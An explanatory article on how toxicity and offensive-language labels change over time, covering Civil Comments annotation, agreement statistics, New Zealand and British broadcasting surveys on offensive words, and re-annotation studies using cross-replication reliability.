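# Label drift in toxicity, offensiveness and social-norm data collected again years later

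## What is a toxicity label, and how can it go out of date?

A toxicity label records whether people who read a piece of text found it rude, hateful or otherwise offensive. Companies and universities have collected millions of these labels. Developers use them to train comment filters and to test whether language models can detect abuse. Related datasets record judgments about conduct, such as whether it is wrong to skip a friend's wedding. Collecting judgments costs money, so datasets often stay in use for many years without being relabelled.

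Label drift is a change over the years in the label that the same text receives, whatever the cause. A remark that most annotators (the people who do the labelling) found acceptable in 2017 may strike most annotators as an insult in 2026, or the reverse. The most obvious cause is a change in what people find offensive. Other causes are easier to see after following a single comment into a dataset.

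### From comment to stored label

Civil Comments was a commenting plug-in for news websites. It shut down in 2017 and left its archive open to researchers. Readers wrote the archived comments between 2015 and 2017 on about 50 English-language sites, according to the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, then had crowd workers label 1.8 million of the comments for toxicity.

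The sample record in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* is a comment from 29 September 2015. It begins "This is so cool. It's like, 'would you want your mother to read this??'" and ends with congratulations. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the labelling scheme, which counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would make someone want to leave a conversation. Annotators chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". They saw each comment alone, without any earlier comment it might have been answering.

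Four people judged the comment about the mother, and none found it toxic, so its score in the file is 0.0. The score is the fraction of annotators who found a comment toxic, as Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bias Discovery Within Human Raters*. A comment counts as toxic once it reaches 0.5, so two of the four votes would have been enough. Across the whole training set, they count 15.9 million individual judgments by 8,899 people, or nearly nine judgments per comment. About 8 per cent of the comments counted as toxic.

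The fraction of annotators who call a comment toxic shows how far they agreed, which a plain verdict does not. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, the fraction is meant as a likelihood, so if seven people in ten call a comment toxic, a model might predict a 70 per cent likelihood that someone will find it toxic. Another Jigsaw dataset, drawn from Wikipedia's discussion pages, records only the majority's verdict, as 0 or 1, according to TensorFlow. A comment that six of ten annotators called toxic therefore gets the same label as one that all ten called toxic.

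*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive language. Researchers settled disagreements between annotators by simple majority in 48 of them, by bringing in extra annotators in 27, by holding meetings in eight, and by discarding the disputed items in nine. Twenty-three datasets did not define what the annotators were looking for, and 78 did not describe who the annotators were. The missing descriptions of annotators matter for drift because nobody can recruit a comparable group ten years later without knowing who was in the original one.

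The sample record from Civil Comments has a field for the date of the comment but none for the date of the judgment.

### How far annotators agree

Readers disagree about whether some comments are toxic. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reply that opens "Another great 'zinger'. You're an amusing fellow." One annotator may read this as harassment and another as mere sarcasm, and the paper treats both readings as valid.

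Researchers measure such splits with statistics that discount luck. Take two annotators who each label the same 100 comments. They agree that 5 are toxic and that 85 are harmless; of the remaining 10, each calls a different five toxic. Raw agreement is 90 per cent, which sounds excellent. But each of them called ten comments toxic, and two people who handed out ten toxic labels at random would still agree on about 82 comments, nearly all of them harmless (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually filled:

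kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement that chance would produce. For the same hundred comments, alpha is 0.45. It also handles many annotators, graded answers and missing ratings, so it suits a dataset in which different people judged different comments.

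For toxicity in Civil Comments, Dutta and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.136, which is "slight" agreement (up to 0.20) on the verbal scale they borrow. The annotators disagreed about 86 per cent as much as they would have if their answers had been shuffled. Experience helped somewhat. Six people with five or more years of work on subjective data reached 0.269 on a set of 50 comments, and four people with one year reached 0.400, but the groups were too small to show whether the extra years made a difference. Agreement can be higher still when a small team answers a yes-or-no question, as in *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025), which reports a kappa of 0.67 among three annotators who marked sentences as hateful or not.

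Low agreement does not necessarily mean the labelling was done badly. Wang and colleagues discuss a distinction between prescriptive labelling, where annotators apply somebody else's rule, and descriptive labelling, where they report their own reaction. A split vote suggests that someone misread the rule if the labelling is prescriptive, but if it is descriptive, the disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to find out about. Prescriptive labels go out of date when the rule changes, and descriptive labels do so when people's reactions change.

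### A label as a probability

All this suggests treating the label as a probability with four conditions attached:

P(toxic | text, annotator, protocol, date)

The protocol is everything the organisers decide: the question, the definitions, the answer scale, the context shown and the rule for combining answers. A stored score is an average of this probability over the few annotators who happened to get the comment, under one protocol, at one time. Most datasets keep the text and the score but drop the information about the annotators, the protocol and the time.

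A comment's toxicity label depends partly on who rates it. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, gave the same 25,500 Civil Comments to three pools of American annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who belonged to neither group. Five people from each pool rated every comment on a four-point scale. For just over 12 per cent of the comments, the average rating from either specialised pool differed from the control average by at least one point. These comments mentioned the two identities more often than the comments on which the pools agreed (71 per cent against about 50). Averages of only five ratings vary by chance, which must account for part of the 12 per cent. The differences ran in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Over the whole set, the control pool was only slightly less likely than the LGBTQ pool to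 call a comment toxic, and did not differ significantly from the African American pool.

Two rounds of labelling can give the same comment different labels by chance, even if nobody in the annotator pool has changed their mind. Suppose that 40 per cent of the pool would call a certain comment toxic, and that the stored label is "toxic" if at least five of ten annotators say so. Ten people drawn at random from the pool will produce that label about 37 per cent of the time. If another ten are then drawn, the two labels will differ in 46 per cent of such trials. This chance disagreement is the noise floor, and disagreement between rounds has to exceed it to support a claim that norms have changed.

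Most datasets don't account for when a label was assigned. Quaresmini and Primiero (2023), in *Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI*, include time in their notation. For software that guesses gender from photographs, they define the probability that a label is wrong at one moment given which label was correct earlier. In their account, a label becomes less likely to be right as time passes, so they propose trusting labels for a set period and then checking them again. They add that the list of available labels can itself become incomplete. Both points also apply to offensive language, though it has no equivalent to the person in the photograph, who can say which label is correct.

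### Four causes of drift

The word "gammon" shows how a toxicity label can depend on when it was assigned. For most British readers the word long meant cured ham, though journalists had occasionally compared a red face to it. In 2017 a children's author posted a picture of angry-looking men in a television audience and called them a wall of gammon. Within a year the word was a common insult for older white men with right-wing views, especially Brexit supporters. An annotator who read the comment "Typical gammon at table four" in 2015 would have thought it was about food, but one who read it in 2019 might well have marked it as an insult.

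Here an old word has gained a new meaning, so which label is better depends on when the comment was written. If it was written in 2015, the writer was probably talking about ham and the second annotator is wrong. A model trained on labels from 2015 will miss the insult in a comment from 2018.

New words mostly make an old dataset less complete, without changing the labels already in it. No dataset from 2017 contains "long covid", one of the coinages that Di Bonaventura and colleagues use to test language models, or any insult invented since. A new word causes an existing label to drift only if a comment used the word before the annotators knew it. New words and new meanings together make up language shift.

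In norm change, by contrast, people's judgment of a word changes while its meaning stays the same. "Gammon" can illustrate this too. People in Britain have argued over whether it is a racial slur, since it refers to skin colour, or fair mockery of an attitude that its targets have chosen. Both sides know what the word means. If opinion shifted towards seeing it as a slur, annotators would begin to mark it as an attack on identity, even though its meaning had not changed.

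The remaining cause is changed measurement, where the organisers do something differently while the language and norms stay the same. Annotators in Ohio may label "Typical gammon at table four" differently from annotators in Leeds, even on the same day. The labelling rules can change too. Wang and colleagues point out that Meta and X have both changed their policies on transphobic hate speech, so annotators who follow a platform's rules would label the same post differently before and after. Screening also affects labels because it determines who annotates. Goyal and colleagues required candidates for their three annotator pools to match the set answers on at least 75 per cent of screening questions, and a different answer key would have let in different people.

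In real data, the causes occur together. Di Bonaventura and colleagues note that "gammon" changed its meaning, usual topic and emotional connotations all at once, and that some terms for Asian communities became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic, although what they referred to changed little. They call such shifts notoriously hard to disentangle and do not try to separate them. Distinguishing norm change from the other causes requires comparisons that hold the annotators and protocol constant, which few datasets allow.

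### Other uses of the word "drift"

*A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses "label drift" in a different sense from ours, one already current among machine-learning researchers: a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of each label. If a news site dismisses its moderators and the toxic share of its comments doubles from 8 to 16 per cent, that counts as label drift in the survey's sense, even if every annotator would judge every comment as before. Conversely, if a thousand comments went from harmless to toxic and another thousand went the other way, P(Y) would not change, although two thousand labels would have drifted in our sense.

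"Concept drift" is a broader term for any change over time in P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels, including a change only in what people write about. Li and colleagues use "actual drift" for a change in P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the input, when the mix of inputs stays the same. This is the closest match to a changed judgment of the same text. They also mention "manual labeling drift", which comes from the task and the annotators' state of mind, and say that earlier research has not dealt with it adequately. Manual labeling drift belongs under changed measurement.

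### The main datasets and their dates

Old labels are still in use. In 2025 Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked 20 language models on four established hate-speech benchmarks, including HateXplain, and recorded no time information for any of the four. The date of the Civil Comments labels is also unclear. Dutta and colleagues call it the 2017 dataset, while Marchiori Manerba and colleagues date the competition built on it to 2018. Civil Research Data (2018) posted the raw comments that November, and Borkan and colleagues presented the labelled set in spring 2019, so Jigsaw must have finished the labelling between 2017 and early 2019.

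For the other datasets in this list, the year is that of first release, which is the latest year the labels can date from:

- Davidson and colleagues' tweets, 2017: crowd workers sorted them into hate speech, offensive language and neither.
- Civil Comments, 2017 to 2019: toxicity scores for news comments.
- Scruples, 2020: verdicts on who was in the wrong in real-life anecdotes.
- ETHICS, 2020: short scenarios with moral judgments.
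- Social Chemistry 101, 2020: rules of thumb about everyday behaviour.
- HateXplain, 2020 (the journal-style citation is usually 2021): social media posts, with the words that led annotators to their verdict.
- Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 2022: pairs of chatbot replies, with a note of which one the annotator preferred.

Developers use preference data like Anthropic's to train a reward model, which learns from people's choices to score new replies. They then train another model to write replies that score well, so judgments made in one year continue to affect what a chatbot says later.

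## Has the public changed its mind about particular words?

Broadcasting regulators in New Zealand and Britain handle complaints about bad language, so every few years they commission a survey to find out what audiences object to. Adults judge a long list of offensive words, many of which reappear in later surveys. The samples are meant to represent the whole adult population, whereas Civil Comments was labelled by whichever workers took the job. These surveys therefore come closer than most datasets to measuring norm change. Their answers are not toxicity labels, however, because respondents judge each word without context, for use in broadcasting.

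### Four surveys in New Zealand

New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority has monitored opinion on offensive language since 1999. Its surveys of 2013, 2018, 2021 and 2025 each covered about 1,500 adults and can be compared word by word. The authority's *Language that may offend in broadcasting* (2022) reports the 2021 survey, in which the research firm Nielsen questioned 1,505 people online in November and December. The authority's *Language that may offend in broadcasting (2025)* (2025) reports the latest survey, in which another firm, Verian, questioned 1,501 people in September 2025.

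Respondents first read a list of twelve broadcasting situations, among them a breakfast radio host, a caller to a talkback show and a stand-up comedian after 8.30 p.m. For each of 31 words, they then answered that it was totally unacceptable in all the situations, that it was totally acceptable in all of them, or that it depended. Among people who had heard each word, the table gives the percentage who chose "totally unacceptable".

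| Word | 2013 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 61 | 62 | 65 | 70 |
| homophobic f-slur | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| r-word | 39 | 43 | 45 | 51 |
| slur for Māori | not asked | 35 | 43 | 47 |
| "coconut" (for Pacific Islanders) | not asked | 39 | 47 | 48 |
| "bitch" | 20 | 25 | 29 | 32 |
| "arsehole" | 26 | 29 | 32 | 31 |
| f-word | 43 | 39 | 37 | 38 |
| c-word | 72 | 63 | 57 | 66 |
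| "Jesus Christ" with the f-word in the middle | 64 | 55 | 46 | 53 |
| "mental" | not asked | not asked | 26 | 20 |

The two reports match on every percentage they share here, but Nielsen puts the number of respondents in 2013 at 1,497 and Verian puts it at 1,500. Nielsen's table of changes since 2018 has the wrong sign for three words, including the r-word, whose two-point rise appears as a fall. The same table shows a ten-point drop for the blasphemous phrase, which went from 55 to 46, because of rounding. More seriously, one of Verian's tables compares answers to two different questions.

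The Authority also added sports commentary to the list of situations in 2018 and news presenters in 2021, so a respondent who rejects a word "in all situations" now rejects it in slightly more of them.

Leaving out people who don't know a word can hide part of a change. About 80 per cent of respondents had heard the slur for Māori in 2021, and about 88 per cent in 2025. Among those who knew it, the share who totally rejected it rose by four percentage points. Among all respondents, the share who knew the word and totally rejected it rose from roughly 34 to 41 per cent.

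### How large a change has to be

With 1,500 respondents, a percentage has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. The margin for a difference between two surveys is wider, because chance affects both samples. If the shares are p₁ and p₂ and the numbers of respondents are n₁ and n₂, a difference passes the usual 95 per cent test when it is larger than

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

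With 1,500 people in each survey, the threshold is 3.6 points for shares near one half and a little lower for shares further from it. For "mental" it is 3.0 points, half the recorded fall. The n-word's rises of one point and then three points could each be due to chance, but the five-point rise after 2021 and the total rise of nine points since 2013 are too large for that.

Of the 26 words that appeared in both 2021 and 2025, 24 had a higher figure in 2025. Verian counts 15 of them as having risen, apparently the ones that passed its significance test. If opinion had not changed, one or two of the 26 words would be expected to pass such a test by chance, so 15 is far too many to have passed independently by chance.

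They may not be separate, though, because the same 1,501 people judged the whole list, and a sample that happened to include more people who are easily offended would raise the ratings of nearly every word. The formula also assumes a simple random sample, but both firms used online panels. Verian weighted its answers to match the census on age, sex, region and ethnicity, but it points out that weighting corrects only for the characteristics used. The survey firm also changed between the two rounds, and one firm's panel may be stricter than the other's.

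Objections to "mental" fell in all twelve situations, which is evidence that the sample was not simply stricter overall. But objections to the r-word and to another disability-based insult each rose by six points.

### Slurs and swear words

Of the thirteen words that appeared in all four surveys, seven became less acceptable between 2013 and 2021 and six became more acceptable. Total rejection rose by nine points for "bitch", seven for the homophobic f-slur, six for the r-word and four for the n-word. It fell by 18 points for the blasphemous phrase, 15 for the c-word and six for the f-word. The typical word moved by about eight points, but the rises and falls partly cancelled out, so the average change across the thirteen words was a fall of 2.5 points.

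In a toxicity dataset, opposite movements like these might likewise leave the overall share of toxic comments almost unchanged.

Between 2018 and 2021, disapproval grew most for racial insults. It rose by eight or nine points for both the slur for Māori and "coconut", and by six and eight points for two slurs for East Asians. Nielsen connects the n-word's place at the top of the list with the Black Lives Matter campaign. Yet disapproval of the n-word rose by only three points, which is within sampling error, and most people already rejected it in 2013. If the campaign affected opinion, the effect was larger on other racial insults, about which fewer people had made up their minds.

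The division between slurs and swearing has exceptions. "Arsehole" insults no particular group but, like the slurs, it became less acceptable until 2021. Verian sorted the words into categories that respondents never saw, and it put one vulgar term for a person who performs oral sex under sexual orientation. The shares for that term were 58, 52, 51 and 59 per cent, a fall and recovery much like those of the c-word. The share for the homophobic f-slur, in the same category, rose every time.

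The result for "mental" is also hard to interpret, because the word on the list stayed the same but each respondent had to supply its meaning. Some may have thought of a cruel remark about a psychiatric patient and others of a party that was "absolutely mental". If more people had the party in mind in 2025, the fall from 26 to 20 per cent reflects a change in how people use the word, and opinion about insulting patients may not have changed at all.

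### Trends that reversed

The share of people offended by the c-word fell by 15 points in the eight years to 2021. At that rate it would have reached about 50 per cent by 2025, but it rose to 66. The same calculation for the blasphemous phrase gives 37 per cent, and the actual figure was 53. Both predictions are 16 points too low. Assuming no change after 2021 would have given smaller errors, of nine points for the c-word and seven for the blasphemous phrase.

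A cut-off makes the reversal easier to see. Suppose, for illustration, that these shares were toxicity scores and that 50 per cent was enough for a "toxic" label. The blasphemous phrase would be toxic in 2013 and 2018, non-toxic in 2021 and toxic again in 2025. The n-word would keep its label throughout, despite the nine-point rise. The r-word would change from non-toxic in 2021 to toxic in 2025, but 51 per cent is too close to the cut-off to be sure of the label from one survey.

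The Broadcasting Standards Authority's web page *Language That May Offend In Broadcasting* describes the 2025 result as a partial reversal of a long-term softening. That description fits strong swearing and blasphemy, but not the n-word, the r-word or the homophobic f-slur, because the figures for all three rose in every survey.

Verian suggests that the c-word, and a slang word for the vagina that also rose by nine points, became more offensive because politicians and others had argued about them in public over the previous year, including in parliament, which drew attention to the words' misogyny. This is plausible, and it would mean that some people who used to hear the c-word as an obscenity now hear it as an insult to women. But a dispute about sexist language doesn't obviously explain why the blasphemous phrase also rose by seven points and the oral-sex insult by eight.

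The turnaround was too quick for generational change to explain it. In four years, only about one adult in sixteen dies and is replaced by someone turning 18. Even if everyone who died had tolerated the c-word and everyone who turned 18 rejected it, the share of adults rejecting it would rise by about six points, and it actually rose by nine. Migration could explain some of the difference. Otherwise, either many people changed their minds or the two samples differed in a way that weighting didn't correct.

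On reality television, by contrast, nearly three-quarters of the words tested in both 2021 and 2025 became more acceptable. The share of respondents who found the f-word totally or fairly unacceptable there fell from 63 to 50 per cent, and the share for "mental" fell from 45 to 31 per cent. Verian suggests that streaming services have accustomed viewers to shows about adult relationships and conflict.

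The question had changed too. Nielsen's 2021 description of the situation gave examples, including *The Great Kiwi Bake Off*, and Verian removed them in 2025. People who picture a baking contest will probably object to the f-word more than people who picture a dating show. Verian also removed the examples for television drama, where attitudes mostly stayed the same or hardened. Those examples included *Family Guy* and *Criminal Minds*, so they would have had a different effect. We can't tell from the surveys how much of the softening came from a change in viewers' attitudes and how much came from removing the baking show as an example.

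### Ofcom's surveys in Britain

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has commissioned similar research from the polling company Ipsos. The latest report, *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), came out in October and follows studies in 2010, 2016 and 2021. Much of the evidence comes from group discussions, and the survey design has changed more than New Zealand's has.

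Participants in Ofcom's 2016 research considered 144 words and six gestures, according to IBTimes UK. They found discriminatory language more of a problem than general swearing. Ofcom's *Attitudes to potentially offensive language and gestures on TV and radio* (2016) reports that some thought the strongest discriminatory words potentially unacceptable at any hour. Blasphemy troubled them less. Church Times' *Blasphemy 'OK' before watershed, Ofcom research says* (2016) reports that exclamations such as "Jesus Christ" were considered only mildly offensive. New Zealanders judged a blasphemous phrase more harshly in a survey two years later, but that phrase contained the f-word, so the two results don't show that New Zealand was more religious.

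The next round was Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and Radio* (2021), for which 368 people each rated all 186 words on the list over five days. They judged each word twice, once for broadcast before the watershed and once for after it. The watershed is 9 p.m., when British television may start showing material unsuitable for children. Ipsos also held 37 online discussion groups and 25 interviews, many of them with members of minorities that the words insult.

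With 368 people, each percentage has a margin of error of about five points. For a word near 50 per cent, two surveys of that size would have to differ by more than seven points to rule out chance. In New Zealand, only three of the 26 repeated words moved by more than seven points after 2021: the c-word and the slang word for the vagina, at nine points each, and the oral-sex insult, at eight. Two surveys of 368 people would have been too small to detect most of the changes there.

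The 2026 survey was much larger. According to Ofcom's summary page, Ipsos questioned 4,289 adults between 2 and 17 March, and at least 1,000 of them judged each of 183 words and phrases. Each person therefore judged an average of at least about 43 terms, whereas the 2021 respondents judged the whole list. That could affect the answers, since a mild word may seem milder after a long run of slurs. Ipsos also held 24 focus groups and ten interviews.

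Ofcom's new word guide rates each term separately for before and after the watershed. Earlier guides did not, although the 2021 respondents had answered both questions. A difference between the underlying percentages for 2021 and 2026 would need to be about six points to rule out chance, because the smaller survey limits the precision of the comparison.

In 2026, British participants again minded swearing less than discriminatory words, because swearing did not single out a group, while they associated discriminatory words with prejudice and exclusion. They also felt that society had grown more tolerant of swearing and less tolerant of discrimination. In 2021, Ofcom's director of standards, Adam Baxter, had also written that attitudes to swearing were becoming more relaxed and that worry about discriminatory language was growing, particularly around race.

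This agrees with the New Zealand figures up to 2021, but an impression that society has changed is weaker evidence than a comparison of two measurements. In Verian's 2025 New Zealand survey, for example, a Māori man in his thirties said offensive language in broadcasting had "gotten a lot more chill", although the figures for 24 of 26 words had gone up. He may have been right that broadcasters swear more, but people can hear a word more often and still object to it.

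### Differences between groups

In New Zealand, answers differ more between groups of people than between years. Verian's comparison of groups uses a looser measure, the share who found a word totally or fairly unacceptable. By that measure, 54 per cent of men aged 40 to 59 objected to the r-word in 2025, compared with 87 per cent of women aged 60 and over, a gap of 33 points. Each group had at most about 240 members, but sampling error accounts for only about eight points of the gap.

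Changes over time were far smaller on the looser measure. When respondents considered words spoken by an interviewee on a news programme, no word moved by more than seven points between 2021 and 2025. Over the full twelve years, the r-word rose from 57 to 70 per cent in that situation.

A modest change in the annotator pool could therefore look like several years of change in norms. When the age groups are weighted by their share of the sample, about 59 per cent of men and 83 per cent of women objected to the r-word. If the pool went from half women to three-quarters women, the share objecting would rise by about six percentage points, even if men's and women's views stayed the same.

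Which group is strictest depends on the word:

- Religion made little difference to the n-word, which 85 per cent of both Christians and people without a religion found unacceptable. For the blasphemous phrase, the figures were 84 per cent of Christians and 53 per cent of people without a religion.
- Three-quarters of Māori and Pacific respondents objected to "coconut", compared with 69 per cent of New Zealand Europeans and 49 per cent of Asian New Zealanders.
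- Half of Pacific respondents objected to "mental", compared with 28 per cent of New Zealand Europeans.

Objections don't consistently rise or fall with age either. In 2021 Nielsen found that people aged 18 to 24 were the age group most likely to reject words about gender or sexual orientation, and the most relaxed about variations on the f-word. People over 65 objected most to the c-word and to blasphemy. In 2025, 71 per cent of young men objected to the r-word, compared with 54 per cent of middle-aged men, and 60 per cent of young men objected to "bitch", compared with 36 per cent of men over 60.

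Readers cannot follow one generation from survey to survey to see whether its members changed their views, because the published age groups differ. Nielsen's youngest group ends at 24 and Verian's at 29. Each survey also questioned a new set of people, so nobody can tell which individuals changed their minds.

### From broadcasting to online comments

Respondents in these surveys were deciding what a broadcaster should air, often with children in mind. Someone may not mind a word in conversation and still not want it on breakfast radio. In New Zealand, 44 per cent found the f-word unacceptable from a late-evening comedian and 74 per cent from a breakfast host, a difference that comes from the setting alone. Online comments have no watershed, and the surveys did not ask which broadcasting situation a comment section most resembles.

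The respondents also judged words on their own, outside any sentence. Ipsos (2021) reports that people often struggled to do this, even when they had clear views on how offensive a word was. A commenter may use a slur against another reader, quote it in a complaint about racism or mention it in a discussion of its history. An annotator can see which from the comment, but a respondent who sees only the word has to guess.

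The speaker's identity also matters. Several New Zealanders told Nielsen that a reclaimed slur offends less when members of the targeted group use it among themselves than when an outsider says it. One woman in her early thirties said she often used the c-word and found power in doing so. Yet when Verian added the spelling of the n-word that ends in "a", which is common in hip-hop, 67 per cent called it totally unacceptable in every situation, only three points fewer than for the older spelling. Ofcom's researchers described scenes that made the speaker's identity clear, such as two lesbian friends on a reality show jokingly calling each other by a slur. Annotators of online comments usually know only what the comment reveals about its writer.

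Some insults contain no word that a regulator would list as offensive. New Zealand respondents gave the example of telling someone they "kick like a girl". Opinion about that remark could change a lot between two surveys without changing any word's score.

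## What happens when the same comments are labelled again?

Finding a change in how people react to whole remarks requires re-annotation, which means having new annotators label old comments. Dutta and colleagues did this with Civil Comments and compared three rounds of labels, which they date to 2017, 2022 and 2023.

### Three rounds on Civil Comments

Jigsaw's crowd workers produced the 2017 labels. The 2022 labels come from *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, for which the control, African American and LGBTQ pools rated 25,500 of the comments. That study appeared in 2022, so the ratings may be older. The 2023 labels come from Dutta and colleagues' ten experienced annotators, or experts, who rated only 50 comments.

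Every round used much the same definition of a toxic comment, but the annotators and procedures changed. The 2022 study accepted only people aged 18 to 35, and the recruiting company picked those who scored highest on a screening test. The 2023 experts had to explain each label in writing and received the study's results instead of a fee.

Annotators from different groups can disagree sharply even when they label comments at the same time. In 2022, four of the five control annotators labelled the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, but none of the LGBTQ annotators did. Another commenter pointed out that a news story had left out that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American annotators labelled this comment as toxic, and none of the control annotators did. These are among the most disputed comments in the set. If the control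 pool had labelled the second comment in 2017 and the African American pool had labelled it in 2022, the difference would look like a clear change in norms.

### Cross-replication reliability

Annotators within each round disagree so much that a simple count of changed labels would mostly measure noise. Dutta and colleagues therefore used cross-replication reliability (xRR), a statistic introduced by Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*. It extends Cohen's kappa to two groups of annotators:

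xRR = 1 − (observed disagreement between rounds / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is the share of pairs that differ when each judgment of a comment in one round is paired with each judgment of the same comment in the other. Five annotators in each round give 25 pairs per comment. The disagreement expected by chance is calculated the same way, except that judgments in one round are paired with judgments of any comment in the other. An xRR of 0 means the rounds agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means everyone in both rounds agrees.

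When the annotators in each round disagree with one another, xRR will be low even if the two rounds are equivalent. Wong and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the agreement inside the rounds, which they call inter-rater reliability (IRR):

normalized xRR = xRR / √(IRR of round 1 × IRR of round 2)

Agreement between the 2017 crowd and the 2022 control pool (xRR) is low, at 0.117. But agreement within each round is also low, at 0.136 and 0.240, so the normalized xRR is 0.117 / √(0.136 × 0.240) = 0.65. This estimates how closely the comments' average ratings would correlate if each round had an unlimited number of annotators.

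Wong and colleagues tested the method on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Annotators agreed little on who was showing awe, both within Mexico City and within Budapest (IRR of about 0.12 in each) and between the two cities (xRR of 0.08). The normalized xRR was 0.69, so the two cities' judgments were fairly similar despite the low agreement within each. For contentment, annotators agreed moderately well within Mexico City (0.45) and within Kuala Lumpur (0.64), but the xRR between the two cities was slightly below zero. Annotators in each city had a shared idea of what contentment looks like, but they agreed with annotators in the other city no more than chance would predict.

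Normalized xRR has a serious limitation for studying drift. It mostly detects shifts in how bad people find some comments relative to others, so it hardly changes when everybody becomes stricter by a similar amount. If every comment became twice as likely to receive a toxic vote, raising the overall share of toxic votes from 10 to 20 per cent, normalized xRR would still be about 0.92.

### What the three rounds show

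Dutta and colleagues report these figures for toxicity:

| Rounds compared | Comments | xRR | Normalized xRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 control and 2022 African American | 25,500 | 0.184 | 0.84 |
| 2022 control and 2022 LGBTQ | 25,500 | 0.207 | 0.82 |
| 2022 African American and 2022 LGBTQ | 25,500 | 0.186 | 0.80 |
| 2017 and 2022 African American | 25,500 | 0.110 | 0.66 |
| 2017 and 2022 control | 25,500 | 0.117 | 0.65 |
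| 2017 and 2022 LGBTQ | 25,500 | 0.109 | 0.57 |
| 2017 and experts with one year's experience | up to 50 | 0.197 | 0.85 |
| 2017 and experts with five or more years | up to 50 | 0.139 | 0.73 |
| 2022 control and experts with one year's experience | up to 50 | 0.128 | 0.42 |
| 2022 control and experts with five or more years | up to 50 | 0.047 | 0.19 |
| The two groups of experts | 50 | 0.351 | 1.07 |

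The 2022 pools resemble one another more than any of them resembles the 2017 crowd, and with 25,500 comments, chance cannot explain this. Greater strictness is also an unlikely explanation, because the share of toxic votes would have to rise from 10 to about 30 per cent for strictness alone to lower normalized xRR from 0.82 to 0.65. The 2022 annotators must have disagreed with the 2017 crowd about which comments were toxic.

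Goyal and colleagues trained one classifier on each 2022 pool's ratings and tested all three on the Civil Comments test set, which has the original crowd's labels. The classifier trained on the African American pool's ratings had a 0.914 probability of scoring a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, compared with 0.903 for the control pool and 0.869 for the LGBTQ pool. Ranking the pools by normalized xRR with the 2017 crowd gives the same order.

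The gap between 2017 and 2022 may reflect who labelled the comments rather than five years of norm change. The same company recruited all three 2022 pools, with the same age limit and the same screening test. A crowd of mixed ages might have differed from these pools just as much if it had labelled the comments in the same week.

### Did background matter more than date?

Dutta and colleagues conclude that annotators' backgrounds affected the labels more than the passage of time did. They reason that if judgments had drifted steadily, the 2023 experts would have agreed more with the 2022 control pool than with the 2017 crowd. Instead, both groups of experts agreed more with the 2017 crowd.

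This is some evidence against steady drift, but weaker evidence for the claim about background. The experts had years of practice with subjective data, and nothing suggests that the 2017 crowd had a similar background. If "background" means identity, the larger comparison counts against the conclusion, since the 2022 control pool was closer to the 2022 African American pool than to the 2017 crowd.

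The sample of 50 comments is also a weak basis for either claim. Dutta and colleagues chose 30 comments from the 2017 dataset and 20 from the 2022 dataset to cover different levels of disagreement in each. They don't say whether all 50 had ratings from 2022. If they drew the 30 from the full archive of 1.8 million comments, only about one in 70 of which would have 2022 ratings, the comparison with the control pool would be based on about 20 comments.

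Another problem is that the normalization uses the IRRs for all 25,500 comments, as dividing the published xRR figures by the normalized ones shows. The experts saw only 50 comments, selected for their level of disagreement, and agreement on those could easily have been different. If the 2017 crowd's IRR on the 50 was 0.25 instead of 0.136, the normalized xRR of 0.73 in the table would fall to 0.54.

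Even if all 50 comments had every rating, chance could have produced the pattern. Based on the published figures, the more experienced group's average verdict should correlate at about 0.40 with the 2017 average and 0.12 with the control pool's. With 50 comments, the plausible range is 0.14 to 0.61 for the first correlation and −0.16 to 0.39 for the second. By a rough calculation, the difference between them is not significant at the usual 95 per cent level, and neither is the smaller difference for the less experienced group. The figure of 1.07 for the two groups of experts is another sign of noise, because the correlation it estimates cannot exceed 1. Wong and colleagues suggest estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data, but Dutta and colleagues give no margins of error.

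### Labelling again with different instructions

Other researchers have relabelled old items and changed the instructions at the same time. Their results are therefore poor evidence about drift, but they show how much the protocol alone can change a label.

Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, took 100 items each from HateXplain, a Jigsaw dataset and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of posts with notes on the prejudice they imply. The five researchers labelled the items themselves, though only three of them worked on the corpus. They gave each item three labels:

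- The strict label was "offensive" if the text contained any word the annotator considered offensive.
- The relaxed label depended on the annotator's own values, and a text could be offensive without containing an offensive word.
- The inferred-group label depended on whether the text would still be offensive if a member of the group it was about had written it.

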